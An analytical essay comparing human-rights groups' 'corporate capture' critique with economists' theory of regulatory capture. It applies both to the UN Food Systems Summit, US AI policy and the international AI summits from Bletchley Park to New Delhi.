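# The corporate capture critique of AI summits and UN processes on AI

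## What human-rights groups mean by corporate capture

Human-rights groups use the term "corporate capture" for the ways companies and wealthy individuals turn public decisions to their own advantage and undermine other people's rights. Since 2021, digital-rights groups and some researchers have made the same criticism of AI policymaking. Governments are working out how to govern AI in forums that include the companies building it, such as the AI summit series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

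The term got its present meaning from ESCR-Net, the International Network for Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. In 2021 the network had more than 280 members in 76 countries, made up of social movements, Indigenous peoples' groups, NGOs and human-rights defenders. According to ESCR-Net's *Corporate Capture Newsletter August 2016* (2016), members pressed for joint work on the subject at a forum in Nairobi in October 2015, and the advisers to the resulting Corporate Capture Project came from groups in Canada, Egypt, India, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The first aim in ESCR-Net's *About Corporate Capture* is a definition that would appeal to "as broad a range of groups and individuals as possible". Campaigners developed the concept to help people in very different places recognise a common problem, not to measure how much influence a company had over a particular decision. Some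 of the difficulty in applying it to AI comes from using it as such a measure.

In November 2021 ESCR-Net sent a submission to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of five experts. There it defined corporate capture as the means by which economic elites undermine people's rights and the protection of the environment "by exerting influence over" public institutions and those who make decisions, both within countries and internationally. ESCR-Net sorts these means into eight "manifestations":

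- Community manipulation: winning over local leaders with money, jobs or threats, so that they back a project their community does not want.
- Economic diplomacy: embassies' support for companies from home, at the expense of people in the host country.
- Judicial interference: influence over courts, for instance through company-sponsored gatherings for judges.
- Legislative and policy interference: pressure on lawmakers and officials for weaker rules, often backed by campaign donations.
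- Privatised public security services: paying police or soldiers to act for a company against local people.
- Revolving door: the movement of staff between companies and the public bodies that regulate them.
- Shaping narratives: using the media to spread a favourable story about development and to discredit those who object.
- Capture of academic institutions: funding universities in ways that steer teaching and research.

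Much of this applies to mines and plantations, and some of it, such as hiring soldiers, is unlikely at a conference on AI. ESCR-Net's *Corporate capture of the United Nations* identifies policy interference, the revolving door and economic diplomacy as the forms relevant to the UN. It adds that UN bodies have come to depend on private money because governments fail to pay their regular contributions or tie their payments to favoured projects, a cause missing from the list of eight. Narratives and academic funding matter for agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions people discuss before anyone makes a decision.

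The definition fits a case only if an elite has influenced a public body and that influence has harmed people's rights. A company's name on a list of attendees is not enough to show either.

### Influence and undue influence

ESCR-Net's older texts, including the 2016 newsletter, use the phrase "undue influence", while the 2021 submission has only "influence". The difference may be due to loose drafting, since the wording varies in other ways too. For example, ESCR-Net's leaflet *Manifestations of Corporate Capture* adds that the elites act to maximise profits. But omitting "undue" greatly changes what a critic has to prove.

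Suppose an AI company sends an engineer to an open UN hearing, where she truthfully answers questions about how the company tests its models. She persuades the delegates to drop a rule they had been considering. If capture requires undue influence, this is not capture, because nobody hid anything, lied or paid anyone. Under a definition that counts any influence, it is capture if people's rights are less protected without the rule.

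The UN panel had asked contributors what separates legitimate political engagement by companies from undue influence. ESCR-Net declined to distinguish between the two, replying that all corporate engagement in multilateral decision-making "carries human rights risks" because companies always consider profit. Mind the Gap (2021), an allied project, kept a threshold, telling the same panel that corporate lobbying "when excessive can easily lead to corporate capture".

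There is a decent case for dropping "undue", because improper conduct is hard to prove and many effective ways of influencing policy are legal. *Corporate influence in the political and regulatory sphere* (2022), a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, accepts that when companies' political engagement harms people's rights, the methods are often lawful. *Corporate Power over Human Rights* (2020), by the legal scholar David Birchall, similarly defines corporate power by its effects on people's ability to enjoy their rights, whether or not the company intended them. But Birchall adds that he does not want to prohibit every potentially harmful interaction. Excluding companies therefore requires a further argument beyond showing that their involvement can do harm. If every contact with a company counts as a risk, the word "capture" no longer distinguishes a forum that companies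 have taken over from one they only attend.

The concept also assumes that companies change what the state does. In *Corporate Capture and Solidarity during Occupation*, Pearce Clancy, a researcher with the Palestinian human-rights organisation Al-Haq, points out that it works best where state policy might well have been different without the companies, and badly where the state already wanted what the companies want. Clancy's example of the latter is Israel's settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory, where the state and firms act together. When Airbnb announced in 2018 that it would remove its listings there, the state pressured the company to keep them. The same doubt applies to a government that wants its own AI industry, since it may favour light rules without any company asking for them.

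The UN panel departed from ESCR-Net's position, writing that business "has a right to participate in policymaking" so long as it does so transparently and responsibly. It quoted ESCR-Net's definition next to one about covert, deceptive or manipulative practices, and adopted neither. Just Ground's *Where is the discussion of corporate capture* objected that the panel had consulted people on "preventing 'corporate capture'" and then almost entirely dropped the phrase, and that the supposed right is "very contested". Unfamiliarity cannot explain the omission, because the panel's chair, Fernanda Hopenhaym, had been an adviser to the Corporate Capture Project, as Sustainable Brands' *UN Forum on Business and Human Rights, Day 3* noted.

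### The argument against multistakeholderism

ESCR-Net's main target at the UN is multistakeholderism, the practice of making policy in forums where companies, governments and civil society all take part as stakeholders. (Civil society here means non-governmental organisations, unions, social movements and community groups.) The argument against it goes like this:

1. States are the duty-bearers. Human-rights law places on them, before anyone else, the obligation to respect, protect and fulfil rights.
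2. Companies have a profit motive in the rules under discussion. That gives them a conflict of interest: they stand to gain or lose privately from a decision they help to make.
3. A forum that treats governments and companies alike as stakeholders gives them equal standing, although only the governments have the job of regulating in the public interest.
4. Among participants of equal standing, those with the most money, staff and time prevail.

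If all four hold, the results will lean towards companies even when everyone behaves correctly.

The clearest account of the third step comes from Michael Fakhri, an independent expert who serves as UN Special Rapporteur on the right to food. In *The right to food*, Fakhri (2021) contrasts multistakeholder forums with multilateral ones, where governments are the source of authority. He argues that a small country has more procedural power than a rich company or foundation in a multilateral forum, but loses that protection in a multistakeholder one, which has no clear process for deciding who counts as a stakeholder. On the fourth step, ESCR-Net points to threats and to the lobbyists, lawyers and public-relations staff that companies can afford. It says the International Organisation of Employers warned governments in 2018 that a proposed treaty on business and human rights could cost them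 billions of dollars in lost investment.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on the forum's rules, since letting a company speak is different from letting it vote. The fourth is an empirical claim that critics have to show case by case.

There is also some reason to doubt that the multistakeholder format is the cause. ESCR-Net's submission gives ten examples of corporate influence, and several come from bodies that governments run. ESCR-Net says Pfizer and other drug companies obtained worldwide patent rules at the World Trade Organization by lobbying rich governments, which then negotiated the rules without the companies having to take part. At the International Seabed Authority, which licenses exploration for deep-sea mining, its complaint is that the commission drafting the mining code excludes civil society. Ending multistakeholderism would solve neither problem.

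### The 2021 UN Food Systems Summit

Critics' most common example is the UN Food Systems Summit, which Secretary-General António Guterres announced in October 2019 and held in September 2021. Fakhri's account is useful because he sat on the team that coordinated the preparations. He finished his report in July 2021, so it covers the preparations but not the outcome.

Governments, the duty-bearers in human-rights terms, had an oddly small part in the Summit. By June 2021, 77 of them had held national "dialogues", but Fakhri found that the conclusions never clearly reached the five "action tracks" assembling the Summit's proposals. Some governments told him they had no clear role beyond hosting these discussions.

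There is also little doubt about the profit motive. By Fakhri's figures, four agrochemical companies control 60 per cent of the world's seed market and 75 per cent of its pesticide market, so they had a lot to lose from any serious proposal on market concentration. Fakhri reported that the preparations left out proposals on corporate power and trade policy.

The organisers gave participants equal standing through an open call for "game-changing solutions". They gathered more than 2,000 proposals, grouped them into clusters, and invited governments, companies and civil society to form coalitions around whichever they liked. Fakhri objected that this turned human rights from an obligation into "a choice among other menu items".

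As for resources, the pandemic had moved the work online, which favoured people with good internet connections, fluent English and time to spare. In *Exposing corporate capture of the UNFSS through multistakeholderism*, Chandrasekaran, Guttal and colleagues (2021) counted 29 private corporations, 9 NGOs, 6 member countries and one Indigenous group behind the first wave of proposals in the "nature-positive production" track. They were writing for the boycott, and their count covers only one of the five tracks, at too early a stage to show whose proposals survived.

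About 550 organisations, universities and social movements had asked the UN to reconsider the Summit by March 2020. Their first worry was that an early concept note named the World Economic Forum, the business-funded body that meets at Davos, as co-organiser. They also objected to Guterres's choice of Agnes Kalibata as special envoy to lead the preparations. She was president of the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, which the Gates and Rockefeller foundations had set up and which critics see as promoting industrial farming. Hundreds of groups later boycotted the Summit.

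In a letter to *The Guardian* that March, Kalibata (2021) answered that "everyone has a seat at the table." She wrote that about a third of the groups leading the work were farmer and civil-society organisations, and the rest came from research, government and youth organisations. She added that no agribusiness was leading any of the work or had sole charge of the outcome.

Kalibata and her critics could both be right about the leadership, because they disagreed about what counts as corporate. The Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition, a foundation, led the work on hunger, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Corporate Capture of the UN Food Summit* points out that the pesticide maker BASF is one of its donors. An official of the World Economic Forum led the team on innovation. Both bodies have ties to business, though neither is an agribusiness. The critics also stretched the category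 by including CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, in their chart of "corporate influence" in the leadership. The two sides contradict each other about Fakhri's role. Kalibata wrote in a letter that he had been leading the Summit's work on human rights since the previous summer. Fakhri reported that the organisers had at first considered him for such a role but did not put a team together until June 2021, three months after her letter.

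The organisers made some concessions to protesters. They added agroecology, a way of farming that imitates natural ecosystems, after a campaign of more than a year. In June 2021 AFSA (2021), an African civil-society alliance, thanked Kalibata for taking up its principles and for recognising the Committee on World Food Security, an existing UN forum, as a legitimate place for negotiations.

It is harder to tell what companies gained. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the Summit found that it produced few tangible commitments and that its pledges had no legal force, so it is difficult to name a decision that corporate influence changed. There is better evidence that this influence shaped the agenda. In Fakhri's account, business-friendly policymakers, natural scientists and economists set the terms first, governments joined later and worked within them, and human rights were added last. But nobody can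 say with much confidence what the agenda would have been otherwise.

The dispute continued after the Summit. Before a follow-up meeting in Addis Ababa in July 2025, the UN Food Systems Coordination Hub, which runs the process, issued a roadmap for corporate accountability. Canfield, Duncan, Madden and colleagues (2025), in *Why food systems governance must be grounded in human rights*, objected that the roadmap relied on voluntary action and left governments to offer companies incentives. The Hub's plan for a session at the meeting, *Business/Towards greater corporate accountability* (2025), gives the private sector a "pivotal role". Fakhri (2025), in *Corporate power and human rights in food systems*, had turned from the Summit's format to the concentration of the food industry, which lets a relatively small group of people shape what everyone eats.

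### The remedies and the tobacco model

ESCR-Net takes its chief remedy from tobacco control. Article 5.3 of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty, obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* (2013) sets out how to do this, as agreed by the treaty's members in November 2008. Under the guidelines, governments should deal with the industry only as far as is strictly necessary to regulate it, and in public whenever possible. They should keep its employees off their advisory groups and out of their delegations to treaty meetings, and refuse partnerships with it and any voluntary code it offers as a substitute for law.

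ESCR-Net wants something similar for industry in general, and in places something stricter. UN bodies would not invite businesses into decision-making or consult them on human rights. They would instead send companies guidance, and letters of allegation when civil society reported abuses. ESCR-Net (2021), a short summary of the submission, limits the ban to forums "where conflicts of interest exist". But ESCR-Net thinks companies inherently have such conflicts, so the narrower ban would cover much the same forums.

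ESCR-Net's second remedy is a two-year gap. UN officials could not work for corporate lobby groups within two years of joining or leaving the UN, and nobody who had worked for any for-profit business in the previous two years could represent a country at a UN event. A government that hired an AI specialist from a company last year could not send her to a UN meeting on AI. The tobacco rules are milder, with WHO asking governments to require officials to give notice if they plan to take a tobacco industry job within a set period after leaving office.

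Third, governments, UN agencies and the UN panel would publish declarations of interest and disclose their links with business, and anyone with a conflict of interest would stand aside. The UN would also have to give up corporate money, such as the grant Microsoft promised the UN human rights office in 2017.

Declarations and waiting periods are fairly easy to defend. The UN panel recommends versions of both, along with lobbying registers and balanced consultation, but still holds that business has a right to take part. Excluding business needs a stronger justification, which depends on the analogy with tobacco.

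WHO gives two grounds for shutting the tobacco industry out. The first is that the industry's product is addictive and kills, which makes its conflict with public health "fundamental and irreconcilable". The second is the industry's conduct. The World Health Assembly, citing experts who had examined the industry's documents, found that the industry had worked for years to subvert governments and WHO itself.

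The first ground works because tobacco policy aims to reduce smoking, and any success at that reduces the industry's sales. A profit motive by itself is a much weaker ground. A company that makes water filters also has a profit motive, but it sells more when a government sets stricter standards for drinking water.

An industry can be useful to the public and still belong in the same class as tobacco. Fossil fuels heat homes, yet the UN panel lists them with tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food as possible examples of "unhealthy commodity industries", for which it asks governments to consider stricter rules. The test seems to be whether a policy can succeed only if the industry sells less. For AI, the answer depends on the policy. A ban on live facial recognition in public places would take that market away from vendors, whose interests are about as opposed to the ban as a cigarette maker's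 are to a smoking ban. By contrast, hospitals, patients and sellers may all want a testing standard for medical AI, though they will argue about how strict it should be and who should pay. A rule that bars the whole industry from every forum treats these two cases alike.

The second ground for the tobacco rules is the record of what tobacco companies did. Anyone who wants the same rules for AI companies has to document what AI companies have done, because an analogy with tobacco can't supply that evidence.

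Governments can require companies to provide information without giving them a seat. Officials' need for that information, the usual argument against excluding companies, is therefore no reason to include them. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments require companies to report on their production, marketing and lobbying while keeping them off the committees. The UN panel calls business an important source of data and expertise, and this is surely true of AI, where developers hold most of the information about their own systems. But an AI regulator could likewise demand a developer's test results without letting the developer help decide what to do about them.

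## How corporate capture differs from regulatory capture

Economists and political scientists usually mean something narrower by "regulatory capture" than human-rights groups mean by "corporate capture". In regulatory capture, an industry, by its own action, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics of AI policy often use the two terms interchangeably. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, for instance, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, counts cases of "corporate capture". But the terms have different standards of proof and can lead to opposite complaints about the same rule.

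### Stigler's theory

The best-known account of regulatory capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Many economists then assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Political scientists had already described agencies that sided with the firms they regulated, and Stigler set out to explain why. Carrigan and Coglianese recount in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he treated regulation as a product like any other. Governments supply it, because only they can force people to obey, and firms give campaign money, jobs and help turning out voters in return.

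Stigler listed four things that firms want from government: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes for their products or favour complements, and fixed prices. Firms usually prefer limits on new competitors to a subsidy, because newcomers can claim a share of the subsidy.

Voters put up with this because the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. In a hypothetical case, a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of five firms and costs each of 250 million people $4 a year. The firms gain $500 million and the public loses $1 billion, a net loss of $500 million. Yet each firm has good reason to spend millions defending the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to save $4. Anyone who did would barely affect the result, and people who did nothing would share the benefits of any success.

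Stigler sometimes wrote as if firms always win, although he did not think so. Within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, two industries that fitted his theory well, and had introduced environmental rules that companies fought. His evidence was also thin. He found that states where railways carried freight over short distances had stricter weight limits for trucks, and inferred that the railways were holding back a competitor. But sparsely populated states would have both longer rail journeys and less to fear from heavy trucks, so the pattern could have arisen without lobbying.

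Stigler's advice to infer a law's purpose from who gains by it had a more basic problem. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, called this principle "logically incorrect" in a 2021 ProMarket article for the paper's fiftieth anniversary. Even an entirely neutral drug regulator may know more about old firms than new ones, because it has seen more of their products. It will then reasonably trust the old firms more, which gives them an advantage nobody planned. The same could happen with an AI regulator that had examined a large developer's models for years but knew nothing about its newest rival.

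### Proving regulatory capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a definition that guards against this mistake. Capture, for them, means that regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

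1. Say what the public interest is, in terms that other people could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

A motive is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The police might reasonably suspect the son, but nobody should convict him on the quarrel alone.

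Some famous cases look weaker by this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US Attorney General, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney expected the Commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. His letter is only a prediction by an interested party, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Another standard example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasting, supposedly to protect existing stations. Wallach recounts in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, that two of its contributors went back to the records and found that engineers, radio manufacturers and amateurs had all opposed the extra frequencies, while some broadcasters had been among the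 strongest supporters.

Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real capture, because they think false accusations are far more common. The requirement to define the public interest still seems worth keeping because, as Wallach points out, people who allege capture can avoid explaining what is wrong with a policy by dismissing its defenders as tools of the industry.

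Capture also comes in degrees. In the simplest version of the distinction Moss and Carpenter draw in the book's *Conclusion*, capture is weak if a rule's benefits still exceed its costs plus what the public loses through the industry's influence, and strong if they fall short of that total. Suppose a safety rule for AI developers would bring benefits of $900 million at a cost of $300 million. If lobbying reduces the benefits by $200 million, the public still gains $400 million and should try to repair the rule. If lobbying reduces them by $700 million, the public loses $100 million and would be better off without the rule, or with a new one. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

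Moss and Carpenter extend the idea of regulatory capture to "corrosive capture", in which companies get weaker rules or laxer enforcement. In Stigler's account, firms wanted regulation they could use against competitors. Moss and Carpenter think industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common.

In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, the judge and leading law-and-economics scholar Richard Posner used the term more narrowly, for firms that subvert the agency regulating them. In his view, an agency that favours firms because the legislature meant it to is only doing its job. He suggested retiring the phrase, because firms now mostly try to weaken regulation and seldom try to take it over. By 2021 Carpenter had come to share some of these doubts, writing in ProMarket that "capture" had become "too sexy for its own (or our) good". He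 thought people used it too easily when a policy disappointed them, though he still wanted scholars to study how industries wear rules down.

Posner's definition of regulatory capture cannot apply to an AI summit, because a summit does not regulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition is wider, since it covers the making of laws as well as their enforcement, but a non-binding declaration is still not regulation. To use their standard, a critic would have to trace the declaration's effect on the laws or technical standards that governments later adopted.

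### Industry influence on US AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply regulatory capture theory to AI, focusing on policy in the United States. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, successful lobbying for a policy that serves the public interest is not capture.

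Wei and colleagues describe some industry participation as "both inevitable and desirable", particularly in AI, where officials need companies' technical knowledge and a view of what they are building. ESCR-Net, by contrast, sees a human-rights risk in all corporate engagement. For Wei and colleagues, what matters is how companies use their access and what policy results. They identify 15 mechanisms of influence, which fall into five groups:

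- Personal engagement: advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, and procedural obstruction.
- Incentives: donations and gifts, private threats, and the revolving door.
- Information: agenda-setting, selective disclosure, and swamping officials with material.
- Culture: officials' readiness to believe people who resemble them, belong to their social circle or have high status.
- Intermediaries: influence through academics, private auditors and standards bodies, the media, and public relations.

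In January and February 2024 the team interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as an important mechanism in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and academic capture in 10. On agenda-setting, interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and publishing voluntary commitments that then became a starting point for rules. On academic capture, one researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and finding that a large share had.

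These numbers reflect what well-placed people believed and do not show that any mechanism changed a policy. The interviewer had also shown each expert a table of mechanisms, which may have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might have struggled to agree on the public interest that a captured policy would harm.

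### The two ideas compared

| | Corporate capture | Regulatory capture |
|---|---|---|
| What companies capture | Public institutions and decision-makers of any kind, national or international | Regulation, whether in law or in the way officials apply it |
| Standard of harm | Human rights and the environment | The public interest, often in the sense of public welfare |
| Whether participation alone counts | Not under ESCR-Net's definition, though its remedies treat participation as a risk in itself | No |
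| What a critic must prove | Corporate influence, and harm to people's rights as a result | A move away from a stated public interest, and deliberate industry action that plausibly caused it |
| Main remedy | Excluding companies from decision-making | Safeguards on their participation |

The two standards of harm can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a government buys an AI system that saves taxpayers $200 million a year in benefit fraud but wrongly cuts off payments to 5,000 people. An economist adding up gains and losses might approve of it. A human-rights lawyer would object that the savings cannot justify leaving people without an income. But the standards don't have to conflict, because Carpenter and Moss leave open how to define the public interest. A critic could define it as the protection of human rights and still follow their standard of proof.

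The disagreement about remedies is greater. Some of Stigler's followers wanted to abolish captured regulation, but that doesn't help when companies have made the rules too weak. Moss and Carpenter prefer safeguards such as independent experts, consumer advocates with a formal role, and officials whose job is to argue the opposite case. For AI, Wei and colleagues add technical expertise within government and civil society, and research funding from outside industry. These safeguards all still allow companies to take part.

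Human-rights groups can reply that it is reasonable to exclude someone before any harm has happened. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from a case about it, and nobody first has to prove that she would have favoured it. This is a fair defence of conflict-of-interest rules, which a forum may need even if nobody has captured it, but it is not evidence that capture has already taken place.

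### Rules that are too strict or too weak

The theories can also lead people to look for opposite kinds of harm. In Stigler's theory, firms seek strict rules that keep out competitors. ESCR-Net and its allies mostly expect companies to seek weak rules, or voluntary promises in place of rules. If a government required a licence to train large AI models, a follower of Stigler would suspect that the biggest developers had asked for it, whereas a human-rights campaigner would suspect them of lobbying against the licence if the government dropped the idea.

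In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf applies Stigler's worry to AI. He argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, cites Metcalf for three features that make AI vulnerable to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Supporters of AI safety rules may still be sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the old story of bootleggers and Baptists, in which Baptists campaign on moral grounds to ban Sunday liquor sales and bootleggers quietly profit from the ban.

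Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues feared weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those downplayed the danger. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, and the other that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The first reason is now much weaker. *Anti-Regulatory AI*, a 2025 paper, examines how companies can avoid strict rules by using privacy technologies to place their handling of data outside existing law, and safety evaluations to redirect regulators' attention.

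In autumn 2026 the AI company Anthropic faced both complaints within about a month. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported in September that some lawmakers saw its campaign for AI rules as an attempt to freeze out competitors. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it put the company's business interests ahead of safety. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised revisions. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the head of the company's federal affairs team as saying that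 the draft left out some of what the company wanted in law. The bill was only a proposal, so there was not yet any policy change for either complaint to explain.

The two charges may be compatible. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what the company already does. Such a rule costs the company almost nothing and may do little for the public, but it can be expensive for a smaller competitor. It helps to judge a rule by how much it would change the behaviour of the company that proposed it, as well as by how strict it looks.

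AI companies also want different things from regulation. The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* that the companies disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Whichever way the state decides, some AI company will be pleased, so a company's approval of the result is weak evidence of capture.

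Companies and investors also accuse one another of capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that backs AI start-ups. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that safety rules might benefit the "massive incumbent" asking for them. An investor took up the point within days, in Harrison's *Who does AI safety regulation protect* (2025). A writer on the forum LessWrong calls it "reverse regulatory capture" when an industry complains of capture to stop regulation. Accusations made out of self-interest may still be correct, but they are not evidence of capture.

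### Three questions for AI forums

Neither idea quite suits AI summits and UN panels. ESCR-Net's covers them, but is too loose to test a particular decision. Regulatory capture comes with a better standard of proof, but scholars developed it mainly for bodies that make or enforce rules. A critic can apply that standard to a wider range of forums by asking three questions:

1. Did the outcome depart from a stated public interest? The critic can take this from human-rights law, an estimate of public welfare or the forum's own mandate, but has to say which.
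2. Did companies act to bring that about? Lobbying papers, meeting records and proposed amendments are useful evidence here.
3. Would the outcome have differed without them? Earlier drafts and governments' previous positions can help to answer this.

Suppose a draft summit declaration commits governments to compulsory testing of AI models, and the final version makes testing voluntary. Emails in which companies asked for the change would be strong evidence that they caused it. But if two powerful governments had opposed compulsory testing from the start, they might have removed it anyway. Agenda-setting is harder to test because, if companies kept a proposal out of the discussion altogether, there is no earlier draft to compare.

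## Company influence at AI summits

The UK government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and devoted it to the dangers of the most advanced models. South Korea and the UK led the second in May 2024. France held the third in February 2025, with India as co-host, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the series has no secretariat or governing rules. The host government largely decides who comes and what they discuss. Anyone who alleges corporate capture therefore has to separate what companies wanted from what the host wanted anyway.

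### Invitations

Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain about the guest list. Their letter, quoted at length in FE News' *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), called the summit "a closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group.

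The official list of attendees is only weak evidence against the corporate capture critique. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 bodies under "academia and civil society", 40 from industry, 27 governments and 7 multilateral organisations. But most of the 46 are universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none is a trade union. The categories are also loose. The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops AI models in Abu Dhabi, is listed under academia and civil society, while Conjecture, a start-up whose head was one of the big developers' loudest critics, is listed under industry.

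Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, was one of three civil-society representatives at the summit table, according to the institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she told the government leaders and executives present that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". The institute wrote in January 2026 that every summit so far had set aside its second day for closed talks between governments and industry.

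The New Delhi summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation. Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) gives its recorded attendance as 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. But the organisers did not let civil society in on the fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and chief executives. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) describes strong civil-society engagement on rights as "woefully absent from the start". That seems too sweeping, since Hickok and colleagues report that the official programme included civil-society sessions, though they object that those sessions had little connection with the decisions.

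The closed day shows that chief executives had access that campaigners lacked, but not that the executives asked for the campaigners to be excluded. Jeni Tennison, head of Connected by Data, wrote in *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* (Deccan Herald, 2026) that the organisers shut out most attendees that day, which looks more like an effort to protect a ceremony than an effort by companies to silence their critics.

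### Agenda

The Bletchley letter also objected to the summit's subject, saying the organisers were "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from "frontier" systems. It added that the companies building those systems now sought to shape the rules. The signatories wanted to discuss people being fired by algorithms, unfair profiling for loans, police surveillance and the growing power of a few firms. Kak went further in AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, which quotes her as saying that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She also said that rules made on industry's terms would entrench the industry, which is much the same worry as Stigler's.

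Connor Leahy, then the head of Conjecture, thought the danger of extinction from AI was real and close, and that companies were admitting the danger in order to carry on regardless. In his view, they did this through "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer promises to build more powerful models only as long as its safeguards keep up with the risks. In October 2023, Leahy and Gabe wrote on the Alignment Forum that such policies were "being used to safety-wash scaling". The campaign group ControlAI applied this argument to the Bletchley summit. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says that all the major AI companies were pushing for these policies in the run-up to the summit, and that the policies would have let them scale up without limits. In *Taking control*, a ControlAI paper, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments by AI companies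 "inappropriate and insufficient".

The letter's signatories see a session on extinction as a distraction from harms that companies already cause, while Leahy might see a session on biased loans as the distraction. To him, an agenda would look captured if it took extinction seriously and then let development continue. A list of topics therefore can't settle whether companies captured the agenda. Kak and Leahy were closer on the remedy, since both thought promises from companies were no substitute for enforceable limits. Even that view depends on whether the promises stay voluntary. One commenter under Leahy and Gabe's post guessed that a regulator enforcing something like a scaling policy would reduce the danger more than a government-ordered pause in scaling.

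Sunak had his own reasons for the agenda. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reports that, in a speech a week before the summit, he said people need not lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about. The companies may have encouraged this view, but many people who wanted to stop the companies also encouraged it.

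Some evidence also suggests that critics got part of what they wanted. ControlAI says that it kept an endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué and that Sunak declined to use the term even when asked. Tennison thinks the few civil-society groups in the room visibly influenced the chair's summary of the discussions. Campaigners have reason to exaggerate their successes, but these accounts fit poorly with the claim that industry had taken over the summit.

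The Paris summit had a broader programme, with work on public-interest AI, jobs and culture, but much of the talk was about cutting "red tape". Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that this talk came from US Vice President JD Vance, President Emmanuel Macron and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, as well as from AI developers. Macron had just announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and AI projects. A president seeking that much investment has reason to promise lighter rules whether or not an investor asks for them.

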